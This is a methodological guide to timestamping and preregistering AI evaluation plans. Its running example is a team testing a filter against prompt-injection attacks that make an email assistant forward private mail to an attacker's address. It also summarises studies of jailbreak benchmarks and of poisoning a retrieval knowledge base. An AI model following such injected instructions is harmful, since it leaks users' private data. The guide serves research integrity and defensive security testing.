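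A separate Bitcoin payment for each plan would be slow and expensive, so OpenTimestamps combines the plans' hashes. Suppose four people submit hashes A, B, C and D. The service joins A and B end to end and hashes the result to get AB. It does the same with C and D to get CD, and then with AB and CD to get a final hash, called the root. The root depends on all four files, and the service puts it into one Bitcoin payment.

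The owner of A needs only two other hashes, B and CD, to prove that A was included. A reader combines A with B, combines the result with CD, and checks that this gives the root. The check fails if the owner has changed even one letter of the file. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and its proofs stay short because each step halves the number of remaining branches. A tree of 10,000 files needs about 14 steps. Todd used OpenTimestamps on the Internet Archive's collection of 750 million files, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. A single tree of that size would need only about 30 steps per file.

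The email team runs one command, which sends a hash to public servers called calendars and saves a small proof file about a second later. The proof is still incomplete, because it contains only the calendars' promise to anchor the hash. After a few hours, the team runs an upgrade command, which downloads the rest of the path to the Bitcoin block. Todd warns in the announcement that the calendars are a central point of failure until then. Once the proof is complete, readers can check it against Bitcoin's data even if every calendar has shut down.

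This independence comes with less precision. An RFC 3161 token gives the time at least to the second, whereas Todd estimates that a Bitcoin block's stated time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day.

This matters when researchers stamp a plan and start work immediately. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) is a study of whether official corrections to laws, technical standards and scientific papers reach the data used to train AI models. Gracia hashed the plan for each step and sent the hash to OpenTimestamps. For four steps, the Bitcoin block came before the first results. For three others, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that those plans came first is Gracia's own logs. Gracia lists all three as deviations.

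Even if those three blocks had come 20 minutes before the results, they would not have proved much more, because a block's stated time can be wrong by hours. The email team should stamp its plan, check the completed proof the next day, and then begin the evaluation.

### Dates that the author can change

The date a computer displays beside a file is almost worthless as evidence, because anyone can change it with a standard command, and copying the file may change it by accident.

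Researchers often date their plans with Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. Each saved version, called a commit, carries a date. The date comes from the author's computer, and the author can enter a different one, so a commit made today can carry a date from a month ago.

Git provides some protection. Each commit has an identifier, which is a hash of its contents, its date and the previous commit's identifier. If someone changes an old commit, its identifier and all the later ones change, so anyone with a copy of the original identifiers can detect the change. But if the repository has never left the author's computer, the author can rebuild the whole history with new dates in a few minutes.

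*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* therefore claims too much when it calls the Git timestamp on its plans an "immutable mark". The researchers argue that nobody could revise a prediction after the outcome without leaving evidence, but this is true only if someone else had a copy of the prediction by then. They also wrote a program to block publication of any study without an earlier plan, but found no sign that anyone had switched it on.

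When a run starts soon after a commit, clock errors can make it unclear which came first. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a study of small classifiers that act as safeguards on a language model, registered 88 predictions behind claims in the paper. The commit came before the recorded run for 83 of them and after it for two. The other three had no recorded run time. Timestamps from two machines put the start of training for those three about a minute after the commit, but either clock could have been off by more than that. The repository is private, and the researchers offer the log of when its server received each commit only on request.

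*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) also relied on a private repository. It studies programs that predict when a robot is about to fail, where the robot is controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers report that they wrote one protocol before seeing its result but first committed it about two hours after opening the result. Even a perfect record of the commits couldn't confirm that they wrote the protocol before seeing the result.

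In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers committed the criterion for one phase at 17:40 but made its formal hash at 21:47, after they had read the table it applied to. Their evidence for the earlier time is therefore a commit date set by their own computer. They acknowledge this weakness and point to a copy of the repository on GitHub.

Pushing commits (uploading them to a host such as GitHub) helps because the author no longer holds the only copy. But the date beside a commit on the host's website usually comes from the author's computer. The host logs when the commit arrived, but most readers can't see that log. Stamping the latest commit with OpenTimestamps is a simple remedy. A commit's identifier depends on every earlier commit, so one stamp covers the entire history up to that point.

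### Choosing where to record the plan

With public registries and archives, readers don't need to work with hashes. The table compares them with the other methods. Zenodo is a repository for research files, run by the European physics laboratory CERN. Software Heritage is a non-profit archive that copies public code repositories.

| Method | What it shows to an outsider | Whom the reader must trust | What the author can still do |
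|---|---|---|---|
| Local file date | Nothing reliable | The author | Change the date |
| Private Git commit | The versions and their order, if the history is genuine | The author | Rebuild the history |
| Commit pushed to a public host | That version existed by the time the host logged it or someone copied it | The host or the person with the copy | Delete or replace the repository |
| Zenodo deposit | That version of the files existed by its publication date | Zenodo | Publish a newer version |
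| OSF registration | The plan existed in that form by the registration date | The Open Science Framework (OSF) | Withdraw the content, which leaves a public notice |
| AsPredicted | The answers on the form existed by the stated date | AsPredicted | Keep the plan private |
| Software Heritage snapshot | The archive had copied the repository by the date of its visit | Software Heritage | Leave other repositories out |
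| RFC 3161 token | Somebody had the hash by the signed time | The authority's clock and key | Never release the plan |
| Hash anchored in Bitcoin | Somebody had the hash by about the time of the block | No single organisation, but the Bitcoin network as a whole | Never release the plan |

A public registration is the simplest good choice for most teams because readers can find the plan and its date in one place. For example, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026, before testing any later model, and links to the public copy.

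The filled-in plan for the email filter, with its prompts and code, is too long for AsPredicted's eight questions. The team can answer them briefly and include the hash of the complete plan. It can also anchor that hash in Bitcoin, which is free and preserves proof of the date if the registry makes a mistake or closes.

### A published plan with an unpublished list of models

An excellent timestamp can still leave out an important part of the plan. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) tested language models on 916 questions about amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law. The first run was on 16 October 2026.

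| Time (UTC) | Event | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 16:18:04 | Nicolaysen publishes the plan, an addendum, a manifest of locked files and a list of excluded questions | Zenodo |
| 16:30:44 | Nicolaysen commits the run protocol and list of models on a local computer | The author |
| 16:30:54 | The first log containing benchmark questions begins, in a pilot attempt that fails | The author |
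| 16:31:39 | A model answers the first pilot request | The author |
| 16:45:40 | The main runs begin | The author |
| Next day | Nicolaysen publishes the protocol and list of models, after finishing the runs and the analysis | Zenodo |

Zenodo's timestamp for the questions, the scoring and the statistical tests is almost 13 minutes earlier than the first log, but it doesn't cover the choice of models. The addendum required the list of models to be published before any result, and Nicolaysen reports missing that deadline as a deviation. The published list also differs from the committed one in two of its five rows, after changes to how two of the models ran. Nicolaysen made one of these changes after discarding a run with 109 answers.

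Someone in this position could test ten models and list the five with the most interesting results. Nothing suggests that Nicolaysen did this, and the later releases include the commit history and an account of every discarded run. But Nicolaysen produced those records, and no public record from before the run can confirm them. Nicolaysen also had not stated in advance a criterion for choosing the models.

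Nicolaysen handled the second run better, publishing the plan, the analysis code and a list of eleven models at 13:53:28 on 17 October, 79 seconds before the pilot began. Eight models reached the analysis. Two of the others were closed to new users, and testing the third required more requests than its free quota allowed. Because the list was already public, readers can see which three are missing and judge the reasons. The pilot's start time still comes from Nicolaysen's own log, so the 79-second gap is only as reliable as that log.

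The study by Guan and colleagues has no outside timestamp. They tested vision-language models, which process images as well as text, as judges of whether a robot had placed a cube correctly. They dated their first planning documents and added hashes to the later ones, but kept all of them locally. They explain that "preregistered" in their paper refers to these documents, and that the dates and hashes record how they worked but are not an independent timestamp. This description is accurate, and other teams with local records should copy it.

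How much the missing timestamp matters depends on the result. In one test, the judge wrongly accepted 148 of 160 cases in which the robot was still holding the cube just below the rim of a tray, and none of the 160 in which it held the cube above the rim. Other researchers can repeat this test, and a flexible choice of analysis is unlikely to produce such a large difference. In another test, five of eight judges passed a rule the team had set for predicting errors, but this was based on estimates without margins of error. When the team later calculated those margins, no judge was clearly better than both of the simple methods used for comparison. Whether the rule came before the results matters much more here, and the evidence that it did is a dated file on the researchers' own computer.

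### Ten plans and one reveal

A timestamp doesn't show that the plan was written before anyone saw the results. The email team could run its test on Monday, then on Tuesday write a plan that fits the results and get a genuine timestamp for it. Gracia acknowledges that the study has a milder form of this problem, since some of its predictions were made after part of the result was known.

A timestamp also doesn't show that only one plan existed. In Todd's example, someone offers a chat log with a year-old timestamp as proof of what a colleague wrote online. That person might have timestamped two conflicting logs and kept the more useful one.

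Suppose the email team hashes and anchors ten plans. The first predicts that between 0% and 10% of attacks will work with the filter on, the second predicts between 10% and 20%, and so on up to 100%. The team then runs the test, finds that 15% of attacks work, and releases the second plan without mentioning the others. A reader who checks the hash and the Bitcoin block will find both correct. If the ten ranges had seemed equally likely beforehand, a single prediction would have had a 10% chance of being right. Because the team covered all ten ranges, it was certain to have a correct prediction, so the released plan is no evidence that the team could predict the result.

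The plans could also contain the same prediction but differ in their judge or main measure. The team would then be running ten tests and reporting only the best one, even though each version has a timestamp.

Cryptography makes this trick easier. A team can anchor the hashes of ten plans in Bitcoin for free through OpenTimestamps, and readers can't learn anything useful about the other nine from the Merkle proof for one. Searching RFC 3161 tokens wouldn't expose the team either, because the tokens don't include the requester's identity.

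One remedy is a public register that lists every entry under its author's name, including entries whose contents are still private. If an author registered ten entries for one study and reported only one, readers could see the other nine and ask about them. A register that hid private entries would be no better than ten separate hashes. Someone could still cheat by opening a second account or using another register, but this takes deliberate deception and leaves more evidence.

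A team can also build a numbered chain of hashes. Each record contains its number, the hash of its plan and, after the first record, the hash of the previous record. If the team releases plan 7, readers know that six others came before it, and the team can't remove one without changing every later record. Before the first run, the team adds a closing record with the total number of plans and gets that record timestamped.

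The chain prevents the team from hiding plans inside it, but the team could secretly start ten chains with one plan each. The team therefore has to announce the chain before the first run, somewhere readers will look, such as the project's public page. It should also state in every plan that no plan for the same data exists outside the chain. The team could still cheat, but it would have to lie in writing rather than just leave something out, and each co-author would share responsibility for the statement.

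Some researchers already publish numbered or complete lists. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* accounts for eleven numbered hashes, and *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* lists five locked rounds, including two early ones that the researchers repeated with a revised prompt. Readers can't verify that either list is complete, but they can see that earlier versions existed.

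### Plans that can't be public yet

Security researchers sometimes have reasons to keep a plan secret. If the email team's plan contains a working attack on a product that people use, publishing it would help criminals. The product's vendor might also block the exact emails in the plan before the test, which would make the test's attacks weaker than those the filter faces in practice. Published test emails may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then do well on the test without being any safer against new attacks.

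The team can publish a hash and release the plan later, but an ordinary hash may not keep a short plan secret. Suppose the secret part is one sentence that names a model, an attack and a success threshold. With 50 possible models, 200 known attacks and 100 thresholds, there are a million possible sentences. An outsider who knows the rest of the wording could hash them all in about a second and see which one matches the published hash.

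A salt prevents this. The team generates a long random string, for example 32 characters drawn from 0–9 and a–f, and writes it on the first line of the file before hashing. An outsider would then also have to guess the string, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. The released file includes the salt, so readers check the hash in the usual way. If the team loses the file or the salt, nobody can verify the plan, so at least two members should keep copies.

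OpenTimestamps adds a random value of its own before sending anything to its servers, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Timestamp Server*. This hides the plan's hash from the people who run the servers, unless the team publishes the unsalted hash on its website.

With an embargo, the team gives the complete plan to a registry, which dates it and keeps it private until an agreed day. Readers and the team have to trust the registry to keep the plan secret. The plan then becomes public without further action from the team, so the team can't quietly abandon it after a bad result. With a sealed hash, the team decides whether anyone ever sees the plan. The Open Science Framework has allowed embargoes of up to four years, and Zenodo lets depositors restrict access to files until a chosen date. AsPredicted has kept plans private until their authors release them, so a team can still hide one. Registries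 change these rules, so the team should check the current limits, and whether it can extend an embargo, before submitting.

Few plans need to be entirely secret. The email team can publish its question, measures, number of cases, statistical test, stopping rule and definition of success, and put only the attack details and test emails in a sealed appendix. The public plan includes a salted hash of the appendix. Readers can then hold the team to its main decisions from the start, even if the appendix stays sealed for years.

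Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) divide their information in a similar way in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, although they report on a finished benchmark. They tested eight models with 264 harmful requests, first unmodified and then altered by jailbreak attacks. The report describes the types of attack, the scoring and the results, including a rise in unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. They withhold the exact attack prompts, templates and code, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly so that developers can't tune their models to the test. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence under controlled conditions.

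The benchmark used twelve attacks, but the researchers excluded one from the results because of a limitation in their automated judges. Publishing a hash of the full set of attacks before the runs would let auditors confirm in such a case that the set contained the same twelve from the beginning.

The email team could also give each of its 200 test emails its own salt and hash. An outside auditor could then choose 20 emails at random and ask to see them, while the other 180 stay secret for future tests. If the team had replaced 20 of the original emails after registering, the auditor would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one that didn't match its hash.

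Even if the emails are sealed, the company whose model the team is testing receives each one when the test runs and may store it or train on it. The team should check the company's terms on data use and finish all the runs within a few days, before anyone has much time to respond. Afterwards, it should treat the emails as partly exposed.

### Fitting the seal to a disclosure deadline

Researchers who discover a security flaw usually tell the vendor privately and agree on a date after which they may publish it. In software security, a 90-day wait is common. A registered plan has to fit this timetable, and the safety of the product's users comes first.

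Suppose the team publishes its plan and the hash of the sealed appendix on 1 March, runs the test from 3 to 7 March, and reports a working attack to the vendor on 7 March. A 90-day disclosure period would end on 5 June. The team can open the appendix earlier if the vendor fixes the flaw in April and agrees to early publication, or keep it closed longer if the vendor needs until July and the team accepts.

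If the team had put the attack itself into a registration with an embargo ending on 5 June, the registry might publish the details automatically while the product was still vulnerable. It is safer to register only the salted hash of the attack and to embargo nothing whose early release would cause harm. The public parts can then appear on schedule, and the team can release the attack separately.

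The team may also discover a serious flaw during development, before it has registered anything. It should report the flaw to the vendor immediately, even if this disrupts the experiment, because users are at risk. The vendor may then fix the product before the test begins. The plan should state whether the team will in that case test an older version, if one is still available, or test the repaired product with new attacks. Either way, the team should disclose that its warning led to the fix.

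When the team reports the flaw, it can send the vendor the appendix and its salt. The vendor then has a dated copy and can later confirm that the attack in the paper is the one in the appendix. If an independent body is coordinating the report, it would be a better witness, because a vendor may have reasons to play down a flaw in its own product.

Some attacks may remain too dangerous to publish in full, for instance when many users never install the fix. To prepare for this, the team should split the appendix into separate files before the test, each with its own salt and hash. It can then release the scoring instructions and the list of targets on the agreed date and show the attack only to an auditor.

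## Showing that the results did not exist yet

A team can write a plan after seeing its results and still get a genuine timestamp for it. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, called this PARKing, short for "pre-registering after the results are known", and concluded that journals and reviewers had no way to detect it. It may tempt people who would never invent data, because it mostly involves doing ordinary work in the wrong order. A researcher with a finished manuscript can register its introduction and methods, recreate the data files with later dates, and then submit it. Ikeda, Xu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the wider problem by using eight questionable practices in a registered study to get statistically meaningful support for a hypothesis they had made up for the demonstration.

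Yamada expected this to be easiest for wealthy laboratories, because running and discarding whole experiments costs money. Language models remove most of that cost. At a cent per attempt, the email team could run its 200 test cases with the filter on and again with it off, making up to 25 attempts per case each time, for at most $100.

PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews study plans before the results are known, grades studies by how well the authors can show that they haven't seen the data. At level 6, the highest, the data do not exist yet. At level 5, the data exist, but the authors can prove that they have had no access to them. At level 4, the authors say they have had no access but cannot prove it. Lower levels cover authors who have the data but have not looked at the important parts or run the planned analyses. The service rejects plans from authors who already know the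 outcome.

When a language model is already public, a team can get replies from it in minutes, so readers have only the team's word that it didn't do so before registering. This is a problem even though the test appears to belong at level 6, because the model's replies don't exist until someone prompts it. To offer better evidence, the team has to test on something it could not have used before registering.

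### Registering a test for the next model

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose running the confirmatory test on a model that has not been released yet. Researchers first settle their whole procedure on current models, trying as many versions as they like. They then register the final version and a rule for which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model is released, they run the registered procedure on it.

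The rule for including new models has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a model qualifies. Otherwise the researchers could skip a model because they don't like its results. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the eligible families of models and setting checkable thresholds, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan should also cover models from a new family.

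They adapted the eight questions on the AsPredicted form for this purpose. The right-hand column below shows how the email team might answer.

| Question on the form | What to enter for a future model | Email team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected yet? | No, because the model is not out | No, and nobody on the team has early access to an eligible model |
| Hypothesis | Expected effect, eligible models and rule for choosing one | The filter cuts the share of broken cases by more than 10 points on the first general-purpose model that any of four named providers releases |
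| Dependent variable | A formula, and a definition of valid output | Percentage of cases broken with the filter off, minus the percentage with it on |
| Conditions | Every prompt and setting | Filter on or off; prompts and search procedure attached |
| Analyses | Exact tests and how to read them | 95% interval from resampling whole cases |
| Exclusions | Treatment of invalid outputs, and when to abandon a model | Move to the next eligible model if more than 10 cases are missing, or if fewer than 20% break with the filter off |
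| Sample size | Number of items and version of the dataset | 200 cases; hash of the file |
| Other | Follow-up models, new families, withdrawn models | Report the next two eligible models as follow-ups |

AsPredicted's software makes it harder to register many versions and reveal only the one that worked, because it flags registrations that are too similar. It also links registrations of similar studies if they were submitted within days of each other, according to Data Colada, a blog by the psychologists who run AsPredicted.

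### How often manipulated results carried over

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. For the first, they asked models whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so presumably AI wrote none of them. For the second, they showed models 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair kept by one person on two consecutive days, and asked which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days to change what people ate, and the second day had fewer calories in 49% of the pairs.

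The researchers then acted as a dishonest colleague who wanted to find many AI-written reviews, or a diet that worked. They used 11 configurations. In one, the prompt included a hint that polished or generic wording might indicate AI, while others changed only the temperature or put ten items into a single request. They counted a manipulation as successful if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

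They ran these configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each time a manipulation succeeded on one model, they checked whether it also succeeded on the next model to come out. If the next one gave no usable answers, they took the one after it. Their main measure was

mitigation rate = manipulations that failed on the next model ÷ manipulations that had a next model to test

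The rate was 17 out of 23, or 73.9%, for the reviews and 32 out of 44, or 72.7%, for the diaries. The 95% intervals are wide, at 54% to 88% and 58% to 84%.

Most of these comparisons covered models that were already public. The first model eligible for the registered test, Grok 4.20, came out six days after the researchers filed their plan. Six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

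A researcher who anticipates the protocol can pick the configuration that worked best on the latest model, or the one that worked most often on past models. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or above under both strategies. It was at least 50% for each provider, though some providers had very few cases. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan would not offer the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated with at least one configuration, and a researcher without a fixed plan could have searched for one that worked.

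The published results also provide a baseline success rate. In the diary task, 44 of 184 valid results (24%) crossed the threshold. Of the configurations that succeeded on one model, 27% succeeded on the next. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next, and many of the successes were probably luck. Tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time.

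The review task showed more carry-over, at 26% against a baseline of 12%. Putting ten reviews into one request caused errors in three successive models, the last of which labelled 13% of the reviews as AI. The protocol therefore seems to guard well against lucky results, as any fresh data would, but less well against errors that models share. It also cannot fix a bad measure, because a judge that mistakes one model's refusals for successful attacks will probably do the same with the next model's.

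A protocol that never found anything would have a perfect mitigation rate, so the researchers also tested whether real effects survive. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really did have fewer calories in 55% to 95% of pairs. Effects detected by one model reappeared on the next model about as often as when the first model repeated the task on resampled data. This is reassuring for studies that use a model as a measuring instrument, because the calories in the diaries don't depend on which model reads them. But security research often measures the model itself, and a real weakness in one model may be absent from the next.

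### Attacks, defences and patched models

The protocol suits claims meant to hold for models in general. If the email team says that its filter helps whatever model the assistant uses, testing it on a new model is fair. Testing an attack this way is also fair, provided the researchers claim that current models share the weakness.

But many security questions concern one product. A company deciding whether to launch its assistant on Friday needs to know how the current model behaves, and testing a model that arrives next month won't show that. The wait for a new model may also be long. In the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, the wait from a random day to the next eligible model from any of four providers had a mean of 14.5 days and a median of 10.3. Going by the release dates in the study, a team that accepted only Anthropic's models would have waited about four weeks on average.

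Patches also make registered tests harder to interpret. Suppose an attack works on 40% of cases, and the researchers report it to the provider, as they should. The provider trains its next model to resist the attack, and the registered test then finds a success rate of 3%, even though the original finding may have been correct.

The researchers can partly separate these explanations by registering runs on both the old and new models, using new cases for each. If the attack still works on the old model but fails on the new one, the weakness was real but did not carry over to the new model. If it fails on both, the original result was probably a product of the search, unless the provider has quietly changed the old model too. The researchers also need separate evidence that nobody had seen the results of the old-model run before registering it, since that model was available all along.

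A stronger model can also make a good defence look useless. If the new model resists nearly every attack with the filter off, the filter has almost nothing left to prevent. The email team therefore plans to move to the next model if attacks succeed in fewer than 20% of cases without the filter. The team should make this decision before it looks at any results other than those with the filter off, and it should report every model it skips.

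A model can exist for months before its public release. During that time, the provider's staff can use it, and providers sometimes give outside security testers early access. These are the people most likely to write a plan for testing the model, but for them the protocol is much weaker evidence that the results did not exist yet. They should therefore state what access they had.

### Writing the test cases after the plan

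A team that has to test a current model can use new cases instead. The team specifies in the plan how it will produce the cases, and writes them only after registering the plan. To show that the cases are new, the email team could insert the attacks into harmless emails posted to public mailing lists after the registration date.

The team may also need to make random choices, such as which attacker's goal goes into which email. If it picks its own random seed, it can try several and keep the one that gives the best results. The plan can prevent this by naming a future number from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable random numbers on a fixed schedule.

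*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether two language models would translate a written theory into more similar programs when it was laid out as instructions instead of prose. Panossian timestamped the plan with RFC 3161 and OpenTimestamps on 4 August, then took 16 random bits from one later number published by the beacon of NIST, the US standards institute. Those bits decided where each format went in 16 pairs of slots. The results supported neither of the two registered hypotheses.

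The beacon proves that nobody knew the assignment when Panossian sealed the plan, but someone could already have tried both formats. The study used 320 requests, and 640 would have covered both formats in every slot, enough to learn roughly what to expect. Drawing 200 emails at random from a finished pool has the same weakness if the team can run the entire pool beforehand.

Testing on new cases ensures that the team could not have fitted its plan to chance patterns in the test data. The team can still predict the likely result. If the filter worked on the development cases, the team will expect it to work again, and that is a legitimate reason to run the test. But the team could still run the new cases five times and report the best run, which Yamada calls infinite re-experimenting. Preventing that requires someone else to control the test or keep a record of it.

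### Letting someone else hold or run the test

Yamada's remedy was to have an independent laboratory collect the data instead of the original researchers. A journal would accept the plan, choose the laboratory and hide the researchers' names. Yamada saw funding as the main obstacle. That obstacle is smaller when a full run costs $100, although someone still has to set up the software and check that it works.

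For the email filter, an outside group could write the 200 cases and keep them secret. The team would send its frozen filter and search procedure, and the group would run them once and publish the result. The group should accept only one version, or publish the result of every version it receives. A team that could submit ten filters would learn about the hidden cases from each score.

Readers can't inspect hidden cases, so they may wonder whether the cases are any good. If the group picks which ones to show them, it can pick the best. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to prove that such a sample is random. The group hashes every case with a salt and registers the list of hashes with several independent servers. A beacon value that appears seconds later determines which cases the group must reveal.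 Each server returns a signed receipt, so anyone can check that the group revealed the right cases, and a missing case counts as a failure.

The group could cheat by registering several reshuffled lists and keeping the one with the luckiest draw. If 10 of 1,000 cases are bad and the beacon selects 100, the draw misses all the bad ones 35% of the time. With five secret tries, the group can get such a draw 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have readers and the group agree on a name for the list in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest. The protection covers only the cases on the list, so it can't show that the group included the right kinds of attack.

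Some researchers hold the test set themselves and use software to keep it closed. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models trained on fluid flow, the software blocked access to the sealed test sets for the second and third experiments unless that experiment's plan was in the repository and unmodified. A frozen script then opened each set exactly once. This guards against an accidental early look but not a deliberate one, because the researchers controlled both the software and the data.

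### Usage logs and pilot records

Researchers who analyse existing data have a similar problem. *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout* proposes recording who takes out a dataset and when, as a library does with books, so that authors can show they registered a plan before they had access. Kirtley, Lafit and colleagues describe such a system, built with common research software, in *Establishing a low-threshold data checkout system using REDCap*.

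Providers of language models log requests, and Panossian retrieved the provider's record of what each request contained. This is better evidence than a file on the author's computer. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), which tested whether Claude Opus 5 accepts false claims, relied on the researchers' own records of the exact content of every request and the reply or error that came back. In two of the three studies, the researchers also committed to secret random seeds before contacting the model and revealed them afterwards.

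Such records show what the researchers sent, but it is much harder to show that they sent nothing earlier. A dataset in a controlled archive has one point of access, whereas a public model is available through many accounts and resellers. If the researchers can download the model and run it on their own machines, no provider has a log. A signed statement from the provider that the team's accounts made no earlier requests to the model would still help, because a dishonest team would then need a hidden account.

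The remaining option is to give a full account of the pilots. PCI Registered Reports requires authors to publish any preliminary studies in the plan and keep them clearly separate from the registered study, which must be able to answer the research question without them. Vaccaro's template calls for much the same history. The email team could add the date of its first request to the model and the number of requests it made before registration, and have every member sign the statement. Readers would still have to take the team's word, but the statement would contain specific facts that could later be checked against a provider's log.

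### Sixty systems scored too early

A team that registers its plan before any results exist can still see the results too soon. It may stop early if the first results look good, or start looking for faults if they look poor. Some plans therefore include an embargo, which forbids anyone to score the runs until all of them have finished.

In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) planned one and reported breaking it. The study trained 60 small systems, called societies, with 12 in each of five conditions. Each society made four successive calls to the same small language model, and each call passed a message to the next. Marincat wanted to know whether a society would handle new combinations of arithmetic operations better if each call could read only its own part of the instructions.

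The order of the early steps is well documented. Marincat published the code and decision rules, and Software Heritage archived them on 11 September 2026. Marincat then drew the random seed that generated the arithmetic problems. Readers have to trust that Marincat drew only one seed. They would not have to if the plan had named a randomness beacon value to use as the seed.

The plan allowed the main evaluation to start only after all 60 societies had finished training. But the software evaluated each society as soon as it finished training, so 59 of the 60 evaluations ran before the last society had finished. Marincat looked at summaries of these results before running the program that applied the registered decision rules.

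Marincat also corrected a file after seeing the results. An automatic check had stopped the analysis because the file listed 1,224 cases for a secondary test where the evaluation had used 2,448. The correction looks harmless because the registered specification implied the larger number and Marincat changed only the file, but Marincat acknowledges that the correction was not made blind to the outcome.

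The early scores probably don't explain the main result. The number of societies was fixed in advance, and the society with restricted reading did better in all 12 matched pairs. Its smallest advantage was 39 percentage points, and the rule required 20. Marincat reports that the design did not change in response to the scores and that runs were repeated only after logged equipment failures. These assurances rest on Marincat's own records, some of which are missing, but they would matter far more if the result had been close.

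The email team could easily make the same mistake, because its attacker stops at the first success and the software therefore has to check each attempt's outcome during the test. The team can have the software encrypt the outcomes as it records them and give the key to a colleague outside the project, who releases it when all 200 cases have finished in both conditions.

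## Recording changes to a plan

A plan often needs to change after a team has registered it. A provider may alter its service, or a colleague may find that the scoring program misses some successful attacks. Sticking to the plan can then produce a worse study, but changing it gives the team another chance to pick the result it wants. To judge whether the team changed the plan to improve the study or to get a preferred result, readers need to know when it made the change and what results it had already seen.

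### Keeping an amendment log

An amendment log is a list of dated entries that the team keeps beside the registered plan. The team never edits the registered text. When it changes a rule, it adds an entry to the end of the log, so a reader can trace every change from the original plan to the final version.

Suppose the email team registers its plan on 1 March and is partway through its test on 4 March. Someone notices that the scoring program reads only the text of each message that reaches the attacker's test address. If the assistant forwards a private email as an attachment, the program misses it. The team's entry might look like this:

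| Field | Entry 3 |
|---|---|
| Date | 4 March, 15:20 UTC |
| Old rule | Search the text of each message at the test address for private emails |
| New rule | Search the text and any attachments |
| Reason | The program missed an attached email in a trial with an invented message |
| Data that existed | 60 of the 200 cases, finished in both conditions |
| What the team had seen | No outcomes, because the software had encrypted them; two members had read error messages without condition labels |
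| Claims affected | The primary measure, for all 200 cases; the count of altered clean emails stays the same |

The sixth field matters most. It should list who had opened which files, since "before analysis" could mean that nobody had looked at the data or that someone had looked but not yet run the final test. The team can also note which way the change might push the result. Here, searching attachments can only add to the count of successful attacks, but it could do so with the filter on, off, or both, so the team couldn't have known whether the change would make the filter look better.

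The team should timestamp the log after each entry, because with a single timestamp at the end, readers would have to trust the dates in the log. The team should also publish the whole log. If it publishes only the major changes and offers the minor ones on request, readers have to accept its opinion of which changes were minor.

Mistakes in the log are also corrected with new entries. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, kept a log this way. The thesis tests a system that answers questions about UK building regulations from a store of documents, into which an attacker slips false ones. He froze the hypotheses on 4 October 2026 and appended 16 dated amendments over the next four weeks. The twelfth amendment changed the conditions under which one part of the defence withholds an answer, and the thirteenth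 withdrew that change the same day. The sixteenth corrected a misquotation in the fifteenth. All the amendments remain in the record, which also helps authors who later have to account for versions they replaced.

### Four states of knowledge

A test can still be confirmatory after a change to the plan if the team made the change without knowing how it would affect the result. Most cases fall into one of four categories, based on what the team knew when it made the change.

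| State | What the team may know | What the changed analysis can support |
|---|---|---|
| No data | Pilots and earlier studies | A confirmatory test, as under the original plan |
| Data collected but unseen | Numbers of runs, errors and missing cases | A confirmatory test, if nothing the team has seen reveals the outcomes |
| Partial results seen | Some outcomes, or one side of a comparison | A confirmatory test on data still unseen; an exploratory result on the rest |
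| Main result seen | Whether the claim passed | An exploratory result, reported beside the registered analysis |

An amendment made before any data exist is as good as a new registration. The team can replace the judge, double the number of cases or drop a hypothesis, and the new plan will apply to all the data, just as the old one would have. But if the model is already public, showing that no data existed before the amendment is as hard as showing it for the original plan.

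In the second state, the team has to watch for information that indirectly reveals the outcomes. The email team encrypts its outcomes, but its attacker stops at the first success, so the number of requests reveals the result. If 40% of cases break with the filter off and 15% with it on, and a successful attack takes ten attempts on average, the 200 cases will use about 3,800 requests with the filter off and 4,550 with it on. Anyone who sees the provider's bill for each condition can tell that the filter is working. A team that wants to claim it had seen nothing should keep the bill from the people who decide on amendments.

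Changes made after seeing partial results require more judgement. If the team changes its scoring rule after seeing the outcomes of the first 60 of 200 cases, it can still run a confirmatory test on the other 140, though the 95% interval widens from about 7 percentage points either side to about 8. It can't pool all 200 under the new rule and call the result confirmatory, because the first 60 may have suggested the rule. Whether a test is still confirmatory also depends on which results the team has seen. The number of attacks that work without the filter limits how large the filter's benefit could be, but doesn't show whether there is one.

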